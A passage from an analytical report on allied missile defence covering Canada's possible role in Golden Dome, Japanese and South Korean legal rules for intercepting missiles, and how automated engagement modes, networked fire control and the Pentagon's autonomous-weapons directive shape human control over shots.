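Relations worsened in November, when The Washington Post reported that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had restricted military cooperation with Canada in a secret memo. McGuinty said he had not seen the memo and that work in NORAD continued (Cosh, *McGuinty Says ‘It’s Business As Usual’ With U.S. Despite Hegseth Memo*, 2026). The Pentagon's spokesperson said the department was making sure that its dealings with Canada advanced American defence objectives (Global News, *Canada unaware of U.S. changes to military cooperation policy, McGuinty says*, 2026). Days later, the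 Pentagon said in a published "fact sheet" that Canada's level of defence spending had limited its contribution to protecting the continent (Global News, *Can’t explain thinking behind Pentagon’s Canada ‘fact sheet,’ McGuinty says*, 2026).

### A voice, or commitment without control

Those who want Canada to join argue that it is already involved in American missile defence. NORAD operates many of the sensors and networks that support it, so the question is on what terms Canada takes part, according to Unpublished's *Should Canada Help Build Trump’s Golden Dome?*. Fergusson told the committee that the United States has tended to share details only after Canada formally negotiates participation. Ottawa must therefore commit itself before it knows much about the system. He still favours a substantial contribution, aimed at making NORAD the command for all of the continent's missile defence.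 Otherwise, he warned, NORAD could become subordinate to an American command and "Canada will be in the dark".

Christopher Coates of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, went further at the same hearing. He urged Canada to immediately declare support for joining the existing American ballistic missile defence, and then seek a partnership on a wider system, perhaps Golden Dome. Canada's location also gives it bargaining power. VanHerck noted that the shortest routes for missiles from Russia, China or North Korea pass over the Arctic, where Canadian territory offers sites for sensors and weapons.

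The opposing case is that Canada could pay for the system, host parts of it and share the blame for its use, while Americans kept the decision to fire. Eric Sauve, a consultant to Canada's defence department, told Breaking Defense that Ottawa should not simply be told what share to finance of a project that is "99 percent US industry". He also said that talk of making Canada the 51st state had badly damaged trust. *Canada's Role in the Golden Dome*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that it is unclear how much protection Canada would even receive.

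The chain of command supports the sceptics. Fergusson told the committee that the Pentagon had assigned Golden Dome to US Space Command. NORAD's commander also heads Northern Command, which gives Canadian officers a close connection to the present interception system, but they have no such connection to Space Command. The planned space-based interceptors could also deepen the commitment. To hit a missile while its engine is burning, they would have to fire within the first few minutes of its flight, perhaps before anyone knew where it was going. Canada could then share responsibility for a shot over another country's territory at a missile that was not headed for North America.

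Both sides can cite NORAD's history. NORAD gave Canada a deputy commander, a part in approving the war plan and control over which of its forces to assign. Canada would have had none of these outside NORAD. But Kennedy did not call Diefenbaker before 22 October 1962, despite Canada's membership. The fear that NORAD will decline if Canada stays out of missile defence looks exaggerated. Sauve expected NORAD to survive even a firm refusal, and Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at CSIS, thought Canadian investment in it would probably continue either way.

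That investment includes new radars that look beyond the horizon towards the Arctic. Karako told the committee that their tracks might not be precise enough for fire control but could still help aim other sensors. The radars will make Canada more useful to an American interception system whether or not Canada joins it. Canada's best chance to ask for something in return is probably before the radars are working, which the government plans for 2029.

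To have a say in how interceptors are used, Canada would need more than money and radar sites: it would need terms like those of 1958, such as joint approval of the firing rules and of the list of places to defend, and Canadian officers in the chain of command that launches the interceptors. If software chooses the targets, Ottawa would have to exert its influence when the two countries write the firing rules. A veto over each shot, like the one Pearson obtained over nuclear warheads, would give Canada more control, but Washington would be unlikely to accept it for the defence of its own cities.

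## Shooting for an ally under Japanese and South Korean rules

Canada gave an ally permission in advance to fire over its territory. Japan has given its own commanders advance permission to intercept missiles, but only those that would land in Japan. Intercepting a missile flying over Japan towards an American island comes under a different law, which requires decisions by the cabinet and parliament. South Korean crews answer to their own government in peacetime, but in a war many would be commanded by an American general.

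### Missiles that would land in Japan

Article 82-3 of the Self-Defense Forces Act lets Japan's armed forces intercept a missile without the government first declaring that Japan is under attack. Under its first paragraph, the defence minister can order an interception if there is a risk of a missile reaching Japan, but needs the prime minister's approval. The third paragraph covers emergencies that leave no time to get that approval. Once the prime minister has approved an emergency response procedure written by the minister, the minister can order the forces, before any launch, to shoot down missiles under it for a fixed period. When a missile comes, the commander only has to judge whether it meets the procedure's conditions. The prime minister then reports the result to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

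Japan's Ministry of Defense (2023) published a summary of one such order, issued on 29 May 2023 after North Korea announced a satellite launch. The order put the head of the air force's Air Defense Command in charge of destroyers in the East China Sea and Patriot batteries on Okinawa and three smaller islands. Crews could destroy a missile only if Japan's own missile defence system had confirmed that it would fall on Japanese territory, and only above Japan or the surrounding high seas. A South Korean warning could help a Japanese radar find the missile, but under this wording it could not by itself justify a shot.

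Japan's forces did not try to intercept the missile that crossed Aomori prefecture in October 2022 because Air Defense Command judged that it would not come down on Japan, Jiji Press reported. Responsibility for that decision has since moved to the commander of the Joint Operations Command, who now directs interceptions through a network that links eight Aegis destroyers with Patriot batteries across the country, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense*.

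Before 2016 the Japanese government issued orders to intercept missiles when a launch seemed near. By summer 2016 North Korea was firing from mobile launchers, which made preparations hard to detect. HeraldNet's *Japan to make missile interception a standing order* (2016), a Yomiuri report, said the government planned to keep an order permanently in effect. DefenceTalk's *Japan military on alert to destroy N. Korea missile* (2016) relayed a report by the broadcaster NHK that the new defence minister, Tomomi Inada, had issued the order on 8 August and was expected to renew it every three months. The law requires a fixed period, so the "standing" order is probably a chain of temporary ones, which a minister could end by letting the latest expire. The government has not published the text, so outsiders cannot confirm that the chain is unbroken. The 2023 order may have added to the standing order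 by moving batteries to the southern islands.

Article 82-3 may not clearly cover hypersonic gliders. It covers ballistic missiles and other objects that would do serious damage by falling, but it excludes aircraft, and a glider stays up by lift, as an aircraft does. Yamada (2024), a Japanese air force officer, points out in *極超音速滑空体に対する措置に関する法的試論* that the US-Russian New START treaty counts a missile as ballistic only if it follows a ballistic path for most of its flight. The Japanese law is broader, and a government would probably treat a glider as one of the "other objects". But a commander should not have to decide whether the law covers a glider during an attack. By Yamada's figures, a commander who relies on ground radar would have about five minutes against a glider flying at five times the speed of sound, and half that at ten times.

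### Missiles aimed at an ally

If the missile is heading for another country, Japan has to rely on collective self-defence, the right to use force to defend another state under attack. Until 2014 Japanese governments held that the constitution ruled this out. A 2015 law permits it in a "survival-threatening situation". The Japanese text of the amended act defines this as an armed attack on a country in a close relationship with Japan that threatens Japan's own survival. The attack must also pose a clear danger of fundamentally overturning the Japanese people's rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Stars and Stripes' *Japan could use Aegis Ashore system to shoot down Guam-bound missiles* adds that Japan must have no other way to repel the attack and must use no more force than it needs to.

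The approvals follow the procedures for an attack on Japan itself, which are in the second chapter of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Peace and Independence of Japan* (2003):

1. The government concludes that the facts meet the test and drafts a Basic Response Plan, which records that finding and the measures it intends to take.
2. The cabinet adopts the plan.
3. The Diet approves the use of force, in advance if there is time.
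4. The prime minister orders the forces into action.

In an urgent case, the prime minister can give the order first and seek the Diet's approval afterwards. The law has no similar exception for the cabinet's decision, and there is no emergency procedure on the public record like the one in Article 82-3 that covers missiles aimed at an ally. The first missile is therefore the hardest for Japan to stop lawfully. If the cabinet made its decision after one strike, the prime minister could order the forces to intercept any later missiles, and commanders would not have to ask each time.

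### The debate over Guam

Japanese officials had considered this problem before they changed the law. An advisory panel's report in "The World and Japan" Database (2014) lists intercepting a missile that might be heading for the United States among four cases used to question the old reading of the constitution.

The case became topical in August 2017, when North Korea's army announced a plan to fire four missiles over western Japan into the sea 30 to 40 km from Guam, which has a large American bomber base. The defence minister, Itsunori Onodera, told a parliamentary committee that Japan could lawfully shoot down a missile fired at Guam. *Japan says it could shoot down North Korean missiles*, an AP report carried by FOX 13 Seattle, described this as a reversal of Japan's position, while *Japan 'could legally intercept North Korean rocket headed for Guam'*, a Reuters report in The Independent,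 called it a reiteration. Reuters was closer, because Japan had already reversed its position with the new reading of the constitution in 2014 and the law of 2015.

Onodera reasoned that an attack on Guam would damage the American deterrence that protects Japan, and so threaten Japan's existence. The first step is plausible because bombers on Guam are part of that deterrent, but the second is doubtful. A single conventional warhead would leave nearly all American forces intact, and a strong American response might even reinforce deterrence. If any damage to deterrence were enough, an attack on almost any American base in the Pacific would meet the test, and the test would exclude little. Onodera's argument is stronger for a nuclear strike, or for a salvo meant to destroy the bombers, but the cabinet could hardly tell what warhead a missile in flight was carrying. North Korea's announced plan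 raised another difficulty, because missiles aimed at the open sea might not count as an armed attack on the United States.

During the legal debate, Japan lacked the equipment to hit a missile flying over its territory towards Guam, according to experts cited in the Reuters report. On the most efficient path, such a missile would be about 600 km up as it passed over western Japan. Stars and Stripes reported that a senior official thought Japan could lawfully use Aegis Ashore, a planned land-based system, for this purpose, but Japan dropped that plan in 2020 in favour of two large Aegis ships. In 2022, Jiji Press still described intercepting a missile bound for Guam or Hawaii as legally possible, provided the government first made the finding.

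### Two commanders with one picture

The United States and Japan have no combined command. Each government gives orders to its own crews, and officers from both countries coordinate at Yokota Air Base, west of Tokyo.

This coordination began with talks between foreign and defence ministers in 2005, which led to a Bilateral Joint Operations Coordination Center. Americans and Japanese worked together there to monitor North Korea's 2006 missile tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *“Air Force Alliance” for the US and Japan*. *Japan Air Defense Command Operations Commence at Yokota*, from the same magazine, reports that Japan later moved its Air Defense Command from Fuchu to Yokota, next to the American air operations centre. A Japanese officer quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, said staff from both air forces would share a common operational picture, a display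 of what is in the air and where their own forces are.

A shared picture helps Japanese and American ships avoid shooting at the same target. Suppose two missiles are coming, and a Japanese and an American destroyer can each fire one interceptor with an 80 per cent chance of success. If both ships choose the same missile, the other gets through. If they take one each, they have a 64 per cent chance of stopping both. Officers in the same room can agree in seconds which ship takes which missile, and neither has to obey the other.

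Japan and the United States have since reorganised their commands. On 24 March 2025 Japan created its Joint Operations Command, which put army, navy and air operations under one permanent headquarters. US Forces Japan had mostly handled administration and relations with the host country, while Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii directed operations. US Forces Japan is now becoming a joint force headquarters with an operational role. In *Advancing the Alliance* (2025), it presented the two reforms together and named China as the main adversary. The first additional American staff arrived at Yokota and in Tokyo in August 2025 for six-month tours, according to Mesimer's *U.S. Forces Japan reaches C2 upgrade milestone* (2025).

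On 1 December 2026, US Forces Japan announced that the United States and Japan had opened a rebuilt coordination centre at full capability, the Taiwanese site yam News (2026) reported. Americans will staff it around the clock. According to the announcement, common communications and data standards will shorten the time the two forces need to coordinate and make decisions.

Even with better coordination, an American officer has no right to order a Japanese destroyer to fire. This protects Japan's control over its own use of force, but American and Japanese officers sitting side by side may be bound by different laws as they track the same missile. If the missile were heading for Guam, the Americans could shoot at once, while the Japanese might have to wait for a cabinet decision.

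### South Korean crews in peace and war

South Korea runs its own system, Korea Air and Missile Defense. Its Patriot and Cheongung-II batteries hit missiles near the end of their flight. The country finished developing a longer-range interceptor, L-SAM, in late 2024 to stop missiles at altitudes of roughly 40 to 60 km. US forces in South Korea operate their own Patriots and a THAAD battery. A data link lets South Korean and US crews follow the same target, but they answer to different commanders.

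In peacetime South Korean forces take orders from Seoul, which regained that authority from the United States in 1994. In December 2022, for example, South Korean aircraft fired at North Korean drones on their own government's orders but failed to hit them. The government does not publish its rules for firing at missiles. Officers presumably have authority to fire in advance, because a missile from Pyongyang would reach Seoul quickly.

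If the two governments agree to raise the alert in a crisis, wartime operational control (OPCON) of South Korean units assigned to the Combined Forces Command passes to its American commander, at present General Xavier Brunson. An American air force general heads the command's air component and would direct air defence. Both governments give the command strategic direction, so these generals' decisions would not be purely American. Much as Canada did in NORAD, South Korea gives its consent before anyone has to fire, through joint plans and by assigning the units.

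Whether a Korean or an American general was in command would make little difference to how quickly a shot was fired, since either would have to delegate the decision. It could matter a great deal when interceptors ran short, because the commander would have to choose between protecting Seoul and protecting the air bases that American reinforcements need, and a Korean general might choose differently from an American one.

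### The stalled transfer of wartime control

The allies agreed in 2015 that South Korea would take over wartime control once three conditions were met. South Korea must be able to lead the combined defence, the allies must be able to deal with North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the security situation must allow the change. The allies are testing South Korea's readiness in three stages. The second assesses the "full operational capability" of a combined command under a South Korean four-star general (Bahk, 2026, *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec*).

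Seoul wants the transfer of operational control by 2028 or earlier, while Brunson has pointed to the first quarter of 2029. On 14 October 2026 he called for new standards, arguing that North Korea's missiles had changed the conditions. Chung Binna, a South Korean defence ministry spokesperson, answered that the transfer would never happen if "the goalpost keeps moving" (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul pushes back against US signal for OPCON transfer delay*). Both arguments have merit. Shin Beom-chul, a former vice defence minister, noted that the agreement allows for changes in the threat, and he questioned whether South Korea was expanding its surveillance fast enough. But North Korea will keep improving its missiles, so a standard that rises with them could postpone the transfer indefinitely.

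The allies completed an assessment for the second stage during their main 2026 exercise but set no date or target year for the transfer, according to Bahk's *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* (2026). Seoul had hoped to settle the matter at the annual defence ministers' meeting. In late October the two sides postponed that meeting until early 2027 and arranged smaller talks in Washington for December (Bahk's *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (2026)).

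South Korea and the United States have not settled what would replace the present command either. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea says post-OPCON transition command setup with US still undecided* (2026) relays media reports that Washington has suggested separate, parallel commands because it is reluctant to put American troops under a South Korean general. On 7 December the defence ministry denied that the allies had agreed to this. The arrangement would resemble a 2007 plan that the allies later abandoned.

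| Arrangement | Who would direct South Korean batteries in war | Who would direct American batteries in war |
|---|---|---|
| Combined command today | American general | American general |
| Combined command as planned | South Korean general | South Korean general, with an American deputy, for units assigned to the command |
| Parallel commands, as floated | South Korean general | American general |

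Under parallel commands, air defence in South Korea would look more like the arrangement at Yokota. Seoul would gain clear authority over its own shots but would no longer share in directing American ones.

### A missile for Guam

Suppose that no war is under way and North Korea fires one missile over western Japan at Guam, about 3,400 km away. A South Korean radar detects it first. On the most efficient path, the missile coasts for about 16 minutes. In 2017 North Korea put the time at 1,065 seconds, or nearly 18 minutes, which presumably includes the engine burn. The missile would pass over western Japan roughly six minutes after launch.

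| Government | What it may share | Whether it may fire | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Warning data with both allies, and tracking data with the United States | Its land-based interceptors cannot reach the missile | Whether parliament would have to approve a shot by a ship |
| Japan | Warning and tracking data with the United States | Only if the missile will fall on Japan, or after a cabinet finding | Whether one missile meets the test, and how far it may help an American ship to aim |
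| United States | Warning data with both allies | Yes, to defend its own territory | Whether a shot from Japanese waters would require consultation with Tokyo |

South Korea may pass on the warning at once, because the 2014 arrangement covers North Korean missiles wherever they are aimed. Seoul also has a stronger treaty commitment than Tokyo. Its 1953 treaty with the United States applies to an armed attack "in the Pacific area" on territory under either party's control, which includes Guam. The treaty doesn't specify what action each party must take, so supplying data might be enough. South Korea's newest destroyers may one day carry longer-range interceptors. It is uncertain whether firing them far from Korea would need a parliamentary vote, but according to Bahk, Seoul says that even widening the operating area of its anti-piracy naval unit would require one.

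Japan's 1960 treaty with the United States covers only attacks on territory under Japanese administration, so it does not oblige Tokyo to defend Guam. Unlike Seoul, however, Tokyo has a law written partly for that case. While the engine of a missile headed for Guam is burning, the point where the missile would land if the engine stopped moves from the Sea of Japan across Japan and into the Pacific. If the engine failed while that point was on Japan, the missile would fall there, and a commander with an order under Article 82-3 in force could shoot. That authority no longer applies once the missile has enough speed to clear Japan.

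On the earlier illustrative figures, the cabinet would then have about two minutes to make a decision that allowed an intercept over western Japan. A ship farther out in the Pacific could wait longer. Either way, ministers would have to agree on whether the attack threatened Japan's survival and whether there was no other way to stop it. The United States has kept a THAAD battery on Guam since 2013. It is unclear whether the law permits Japan to fire if that battery might stop the missile, and the government has not said publicly how likely an American interception would have to be to count as another way.

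Japan could help without firing, but Japanese governments have long held that the constitution forbids support so closely tied to another country's use of force that it becomes part of it. They accept general exchanges of information, but a stream of data precise enough to guide an American interceptor would be harder to justify, at least before the cabinet has made its finding. A common picture at Yokota makes the two kinds of sharing difficult to separate, because one officer can use a track as a warning while another uses the same track as the basis for a shot.

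The United States can fire in its own defence without asking either ally. But a 1960 exchange of notes requires it to consult Tokyo before using bases in Japan for combat operations other than the defence of Japan. A destroyer from Yokosuka that fires on the high seas probably falls outside this rule, but this is less certain if it fires from Japanese waters. With so few minutes available, an American ship would probably take the first shot, using a track that a South Korean radar started and Japanese radars helped refine.

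## How automated engagement works

The American ship most likely to take the first shot at a missile bound for Guam would carry Aegis, as Japanese and South Korean destroyers do. Depending on its mode, an Aegis ship can wait for an officer to order each shot or fire by itself under rules the crew entered beforehand. In automatic mode, an ally can influence the shot only while people are still writing those rules.

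### A rule set on a warship

The US Navy uses "doctrine" to mean the if-then rules that set how a combat system responds to a track. If the track's speed, heading, height, range and identification meet certain conditions, the system responds in a set way, for instance by alerting an operator, assigning a weapon or firing. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ship combat system manuals, describes how crews insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats".

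Crews also choose a mode. In manual mode, a person picks the target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes a target and a weapon, and a person approves. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets the rules unless an operator stops it.

Suppose a destroyer is in automatic mode with one firing rule that has five conditions. The figures are invented because navies keep the real ones secret. A transponder is a device that answers requests for identification.

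| Condition for firing | Incoming missile | Airliner overhead | Allied jet with a broken transponder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than 250 m/s | 300 m/s: met | 230 m/s: not met | 280 m/s: met |
| Lower than 100 m | 10 m: met | 10,000 m: not met | 80 m: met |
| Heading within 5 degrees of the ship | Met | Met | Met |
| Closer than 25 km | Met | Met | Met |
| No friendly or civilian reply | Met | Not met | Met |
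| Result | Fire | Hold | Fire |

The airliner fails three conditions, but the rule does not distinguish the jet from the missile. The crew could add an exempt corridor for returning aircraft or switch out of automatic mode while allied jets are near. Former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work notes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that Aegis and Patriot can both revert quickly to human control, and that this is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

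A missile flying 10 metres above the sea comes into view of a radar 20 metres up when it is about 31 km away, a little over 100 seconds from impact. The engagement would then run as follows:

1. The radar measures the missile several times, and the computer works out its speed and heading.
2. The ship sends an identification request and gets no reply.
3. Twenty seconds after detection, the missile comes within 25 km and so meets the last condition. The ship launches an interceptor.
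4. Flying at an average of 900 m/s, the interceptor reaches the missile 21 seconds later, about 19 km from the ship.
5. If the interceptor misses, the ship takes five seconds to establish this and fires again.

On these figures, the ship gets four attempts before the missile is within 5 km, assumed here to be the interceptor's minimum range. In semi-automatic mode, if an officer took 30 seconds to approve the engagement, the ship would get only two attempts. If each attempt has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping the missile falls from 99.8 to 96 per cent. A commander might well accept that loss to have a person check the target.

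If eight missiles arrive together and the officer approves each engagement separately, the ship would engage only two of them. The third approval would come 90 seconds after the missiles cross the 25 km line, but they reach the ship after 83 seconds. According to Work, these systems have an automatic mode because some raids would overwhelm human operators. The officer could also approve all eight tracks at once, which is quick but leaves little chance of noticing that one of them is the allied jet.

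Some legal limits translate easily into conditions a computer can check. Japan's May 2023 order allowed crews to destroy only missiles that would fall on Japanese territory, which a computer can test by predicting the point of impact. But a computer could not determine from measurements whether an attack on Guam threatens Japan's survival, so a person would have to decide that before anyone switched on a rule that depended on it.

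### Patriot and close-in guns

Patriot, a land-based system that the US Army introduced in the 1980s, uses a computer to classify targets largely by how they fly. An object falling steeply at several times the speed of sound is probably a ballistic missile, and one diving fast towards the radar may be a missile built to home in on radar signals. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at targets it has classified as threats unless the crew stops it. The crew may have little time to do so, because a missile descending at 1.5 km per second covers its last 30 km in 20 seconds.

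Classifying a target by its behaviour works without the target's cooperation, but a friendly aircraft can be misclassified as a weapon if it flies like one. This kind of error contributed to one of Patriot's accidental shootings of allied aircraft in 2003.

Close-in guns such as Phalanx leave even less time. If the gun can hit a target 2 km away, it has under seven seconds to stop a missile flying at 300 m/s. A sailor who needs three seconds to notice a mistake and press a button uses almost half that time.

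The gun is the most automated of these weapons but probably the least worrying for allies, because it can only hit something that has almost reached the ship. A Patriot battery near a border can hit an aircraft on the other side, so a wrong classification could involve a neighbouring state.

### In the loop and on the loop

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sorts them by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets. The technology's sophistication doesn't count. A Congressional Research Service (2026) primer matches the directive's categories to three common phrases:

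- With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive calls it semi-autonomous.
- With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets itself, while operators can watch and halt it.
- With a human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by when the target is chosen. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon finds its own target after a person activates it. By this test, the missiles that NATO pilots fired at drones over the Baltic states in 2026 were semi-autonomous, because the pilots chose their targets before firing.

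The destroyer in the example has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, so switching modes changes the ship's category. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, although the weapons can operate fully autonomously. An ally inspecting such a weapon would learn little about how its owner plans to use it in a war, and the owner could change that plan without visibly altering the weapon.

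The time available to intervene also limits how useful it is to have an officer "on the loop". The supervising officer on the destroyer has 20 seconds between detection and the first launch, which is enough to stop the system if something already looks wrong, but hardly enough to investigate an unfamiliar track.

### One ally's radar and another's missile

A traditional battery relies mainly on its own radar to engage targets. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) instead merges measurements from several sensors into a single track, and a fire-control centre can assign the target to any suitable launcher on the network. One unit's radar can therefore guide an interceptor fired by another. Poland has bought the system for its Patriot batteries.

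Networked radars help most against low-flying targets. A low-flying cruise missile may be only three minutes away when a battery's own radar first detects it. A radar 100 km farther forward along the missile's path would add almost seven minutes of warning, enough to telephone a minister. Networking can therefore give people more time to decide, as well as speed up the automated system.

Merging radar data from several countries also brings new errors. If one radar's bearing is off by half a degree, it misplaces an object 100 km away by about 870 metres. The network might then show one missile as two and fire an interceptor at a target that isn't there. Worse, it might attach a drone's track to an airliner's identity, or the reverse. An operator who sees only the merged picture may not know which country's radar caused the mistake.

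Suppose a Lithuanian radar finds a drone, American software recommends an engagement and a Polish battery fires. Whoever commands the battery has formal authority over the shot, whether that is a Polish officer or a NATO commander acting within Poland's caveats. Lithuania doesn't gain the right to order the shot by supplying the track, and neither does a company or government by supplying the software. If an officer approves the shot, it is fairly clear who made the decision.

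In automatic mode, there may be no officer who decided to fire at a particular drone. The commander who switched the mode on, perhaps hours earlier, shaped the outcome, as did the staff officers who wrote the firing rules and the engineers who determined how the software merges tracks and ranks threats. It is sensible to say that the commander authorised the shot, but only if the commander knew how the rules would treat other countries' data.

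CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) goes further and argues that the software itself should count as an autonomous weapon. Its proposed definition would cover any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The paper argues that the current category is still taken to mean the drone or missile, although targets are increasingly chosen elsewhere. It is mostly about drones in land warfare, but the argument fits air defence well. In a networked system, the interceptor does not pick its target, so a review of the interceptor alone would miss the software that does, which is the part allies have most reason to worry about.

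Defining the software as part of a weapon would still leave open which government is responsible. It might make the question harder, because the American supplier would then have provided part of a weapon that fired a Polish missile. The main benefit would be that the software would have to pass the testing and approval that weapons require.

The network's software has to apply each ally's national caveats to that ally's launchers. If one ally requires visual confirmation and the software omits that condition, an automatic mode could fire the ally's missiles in breach of its own government's limits. With the caveat included, the network can pass over the restricted launcher and assign the target to one whose owner sets fewer conditions. That would solve SACEUR's problem of speed without overruling the stricter government. But the more permissive allies would use up their interceptors first,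 and most of the missiles that hit something by mistake would be theirs, even though the stricter ally's radar might have supplied the track.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

The automatic modes described so far can use rules that people have written. Such rules are readable and always give the same result for the same measurements. A machine-learning system derives its criteria from examples, such as thousands of labelled radar tracks, and usually produces a probability that a new track belongs to a given class.

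This difference affects how allies can consent to the system. They can debate whether 25 km is too far away to fire, but not each of the millions of numbers inside a trained model. For a trained model, they could instead approve the test results and the probability threshold at which the system may act.

A classifier that does well in tests can still produce mostly false alerts when hostile aircraft are rare. Suppose that radars follow 1,000 aircraft in a day, two of them hostile, and that a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time about both hostile and harmless ones. It would probably flag both hostile aircraft and about ten harmless ones, so about five out of six alerts would be false. That share of false alerts is acceptable for deciding which tracks a person should look at, but far too high for deciding when to fire.

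Public evidence suggests that air defence uses machine learning before the decision to fire. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that some parts of missile defence, such as target warning, already have AI elements. In April, the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in autonomous weapon systems. This does not rule out smaller, specialised models or models used in secret.

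The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough", though he accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. His objection was about reliability, so it could weaken as models improve.

Work expects AI to reduce mistakes. In an analysis he cites of combat in Afghanistan, misidentified targets accounted for about half the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those errors. He also warns that current AI is brittle in unexpected circumstances. Better average performance might not reassure an ally, because an adversary would look for the circumstances in which the classifier fails.

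### Plans for more automation

The US Army has described the most concrete plan. In March 2025 Major General Frank Lozano, who ran its missile and space programmes, told Defense News that the Army wanted AI-enabled fire control, more remote operation and more autonomous systems, partly to reduce the number of soldiers needed. The work on operators' tasks would proceed in four steps:

1. Define what people do at each terminal in an IBCS fire-control centre or at a launcher.
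2. Identify the data that prompt each action.
3. Write a "decision rubric" that connects the data to the decision.
4. Code algorithms that apply the rubric.

Lozano said there would be "trigger points" at which the software must return a decision to a person because it lacks the authority to make it. He did not say where the Army would put those points, which will determine how much human control remains. A trigger at every launch would keep a person in the loop, while one that applied only to crewed aircraft would leave decisions about drones and missiles to the software. Some of his examples of automation were routine tasks, such as checking that a system's clock matches satellite time, and automating those does not reduce anyone's authority.

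The Army planned to develop this technology on Guam's defences, which it expected to have working in about 2027, and then adapt it for Golden Dome, the American missile shield that Canada may join. When Lozano spoke, his office was still working out what to ask of industry. It had begun talks with Anduril, a defence company that had bought the firm writing IBCS's fire-control software.

Pentagon slides shown at a Golden Dome briefing for companies in August 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" and the phrase "any sensor, any shooter". Defense One, which obtained the slides, reported that officials did not explain what the concept would mean in practice. One participant said that AI was needed because the system might face hundreds of missiles from Russia or China instead of a handful from North Korea or Iran.

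Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton was more specific at a separate event that week. He described moving people from in the loop to on the loop for fire control, and cutting the number needed from a dozen to "two men in a can". He was describing a possible product, and the slides don't show that the Pentagon had adopted the staffing he described.

NATO's known use of AI is less directly connected to firing weapons. In 2025 its operations command bought a version of the Maven Smart System, American software that combines surveillance data for military staff. CSIS describes the American version as built for intelligence and targeting, and so far ill-suited to directing thousands of unmanned systems in real time. Such software could shorten the time between detection and a commander's decision, but it does not fire weapons itself.

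### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that level as a person approving each shot. According to Work, the directive requires neither a human in the loop nor a human on the loop, and it sets up a process for senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy.

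That process has two stages. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

Most automated air defence does not need this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers the defence of installations, vehicles, ships and other platforms with people on them. It also covers networked defence, even if the weapon is not at the installation it protects. A destroyer in automatic mode is therefore clearly exempt.

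The exemption does not cover everything in this field. It fits missiles and drones better than piloted jets. It also refers to local defence, a term that poorly describes a shield over a continent or a network protecting a whole allied country. If Golden Dome's software selected targets and fired under human supervision, the Pentagon would struggle to argue that no senior review was necessary. Without that supervision, the exemption would not apply.

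Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. The armed services must test them against realistic countermeasures, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request more input. Officials must also document why an exemption applies. The directive governs the US Defense Department, so it does not bind foreign crews using the same weapons. Under the directive, sales to allies follow the ordinary rules on exports and technology disclosure.

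President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one that allies can read.

The memorandum could lead to looser or tighter rules, because it requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires the revised directive to respect the chain of command. It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. Allies that rely on American fire-control software might reasonably want the same guarantee from Washington.

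In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the risks that a rapid revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. A press release from his office also raised risks to civilians in host nations. Those countries have some leverage because they can attach conditions to the use of bases on their territory. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials as hurrying to meet the 90-day deadline.

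The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would bring US policy closer to CSIS's view that software can matter as much as the weapon it directs. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

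### Whether people are too slow

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defence for research and engineering, argues that people cannot run Golden Dome fast enough. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports that she believes defence against hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks needs command systems that decide without human input. Officials who describe the plans talk instead about trigger points, supervision and the chain of command.

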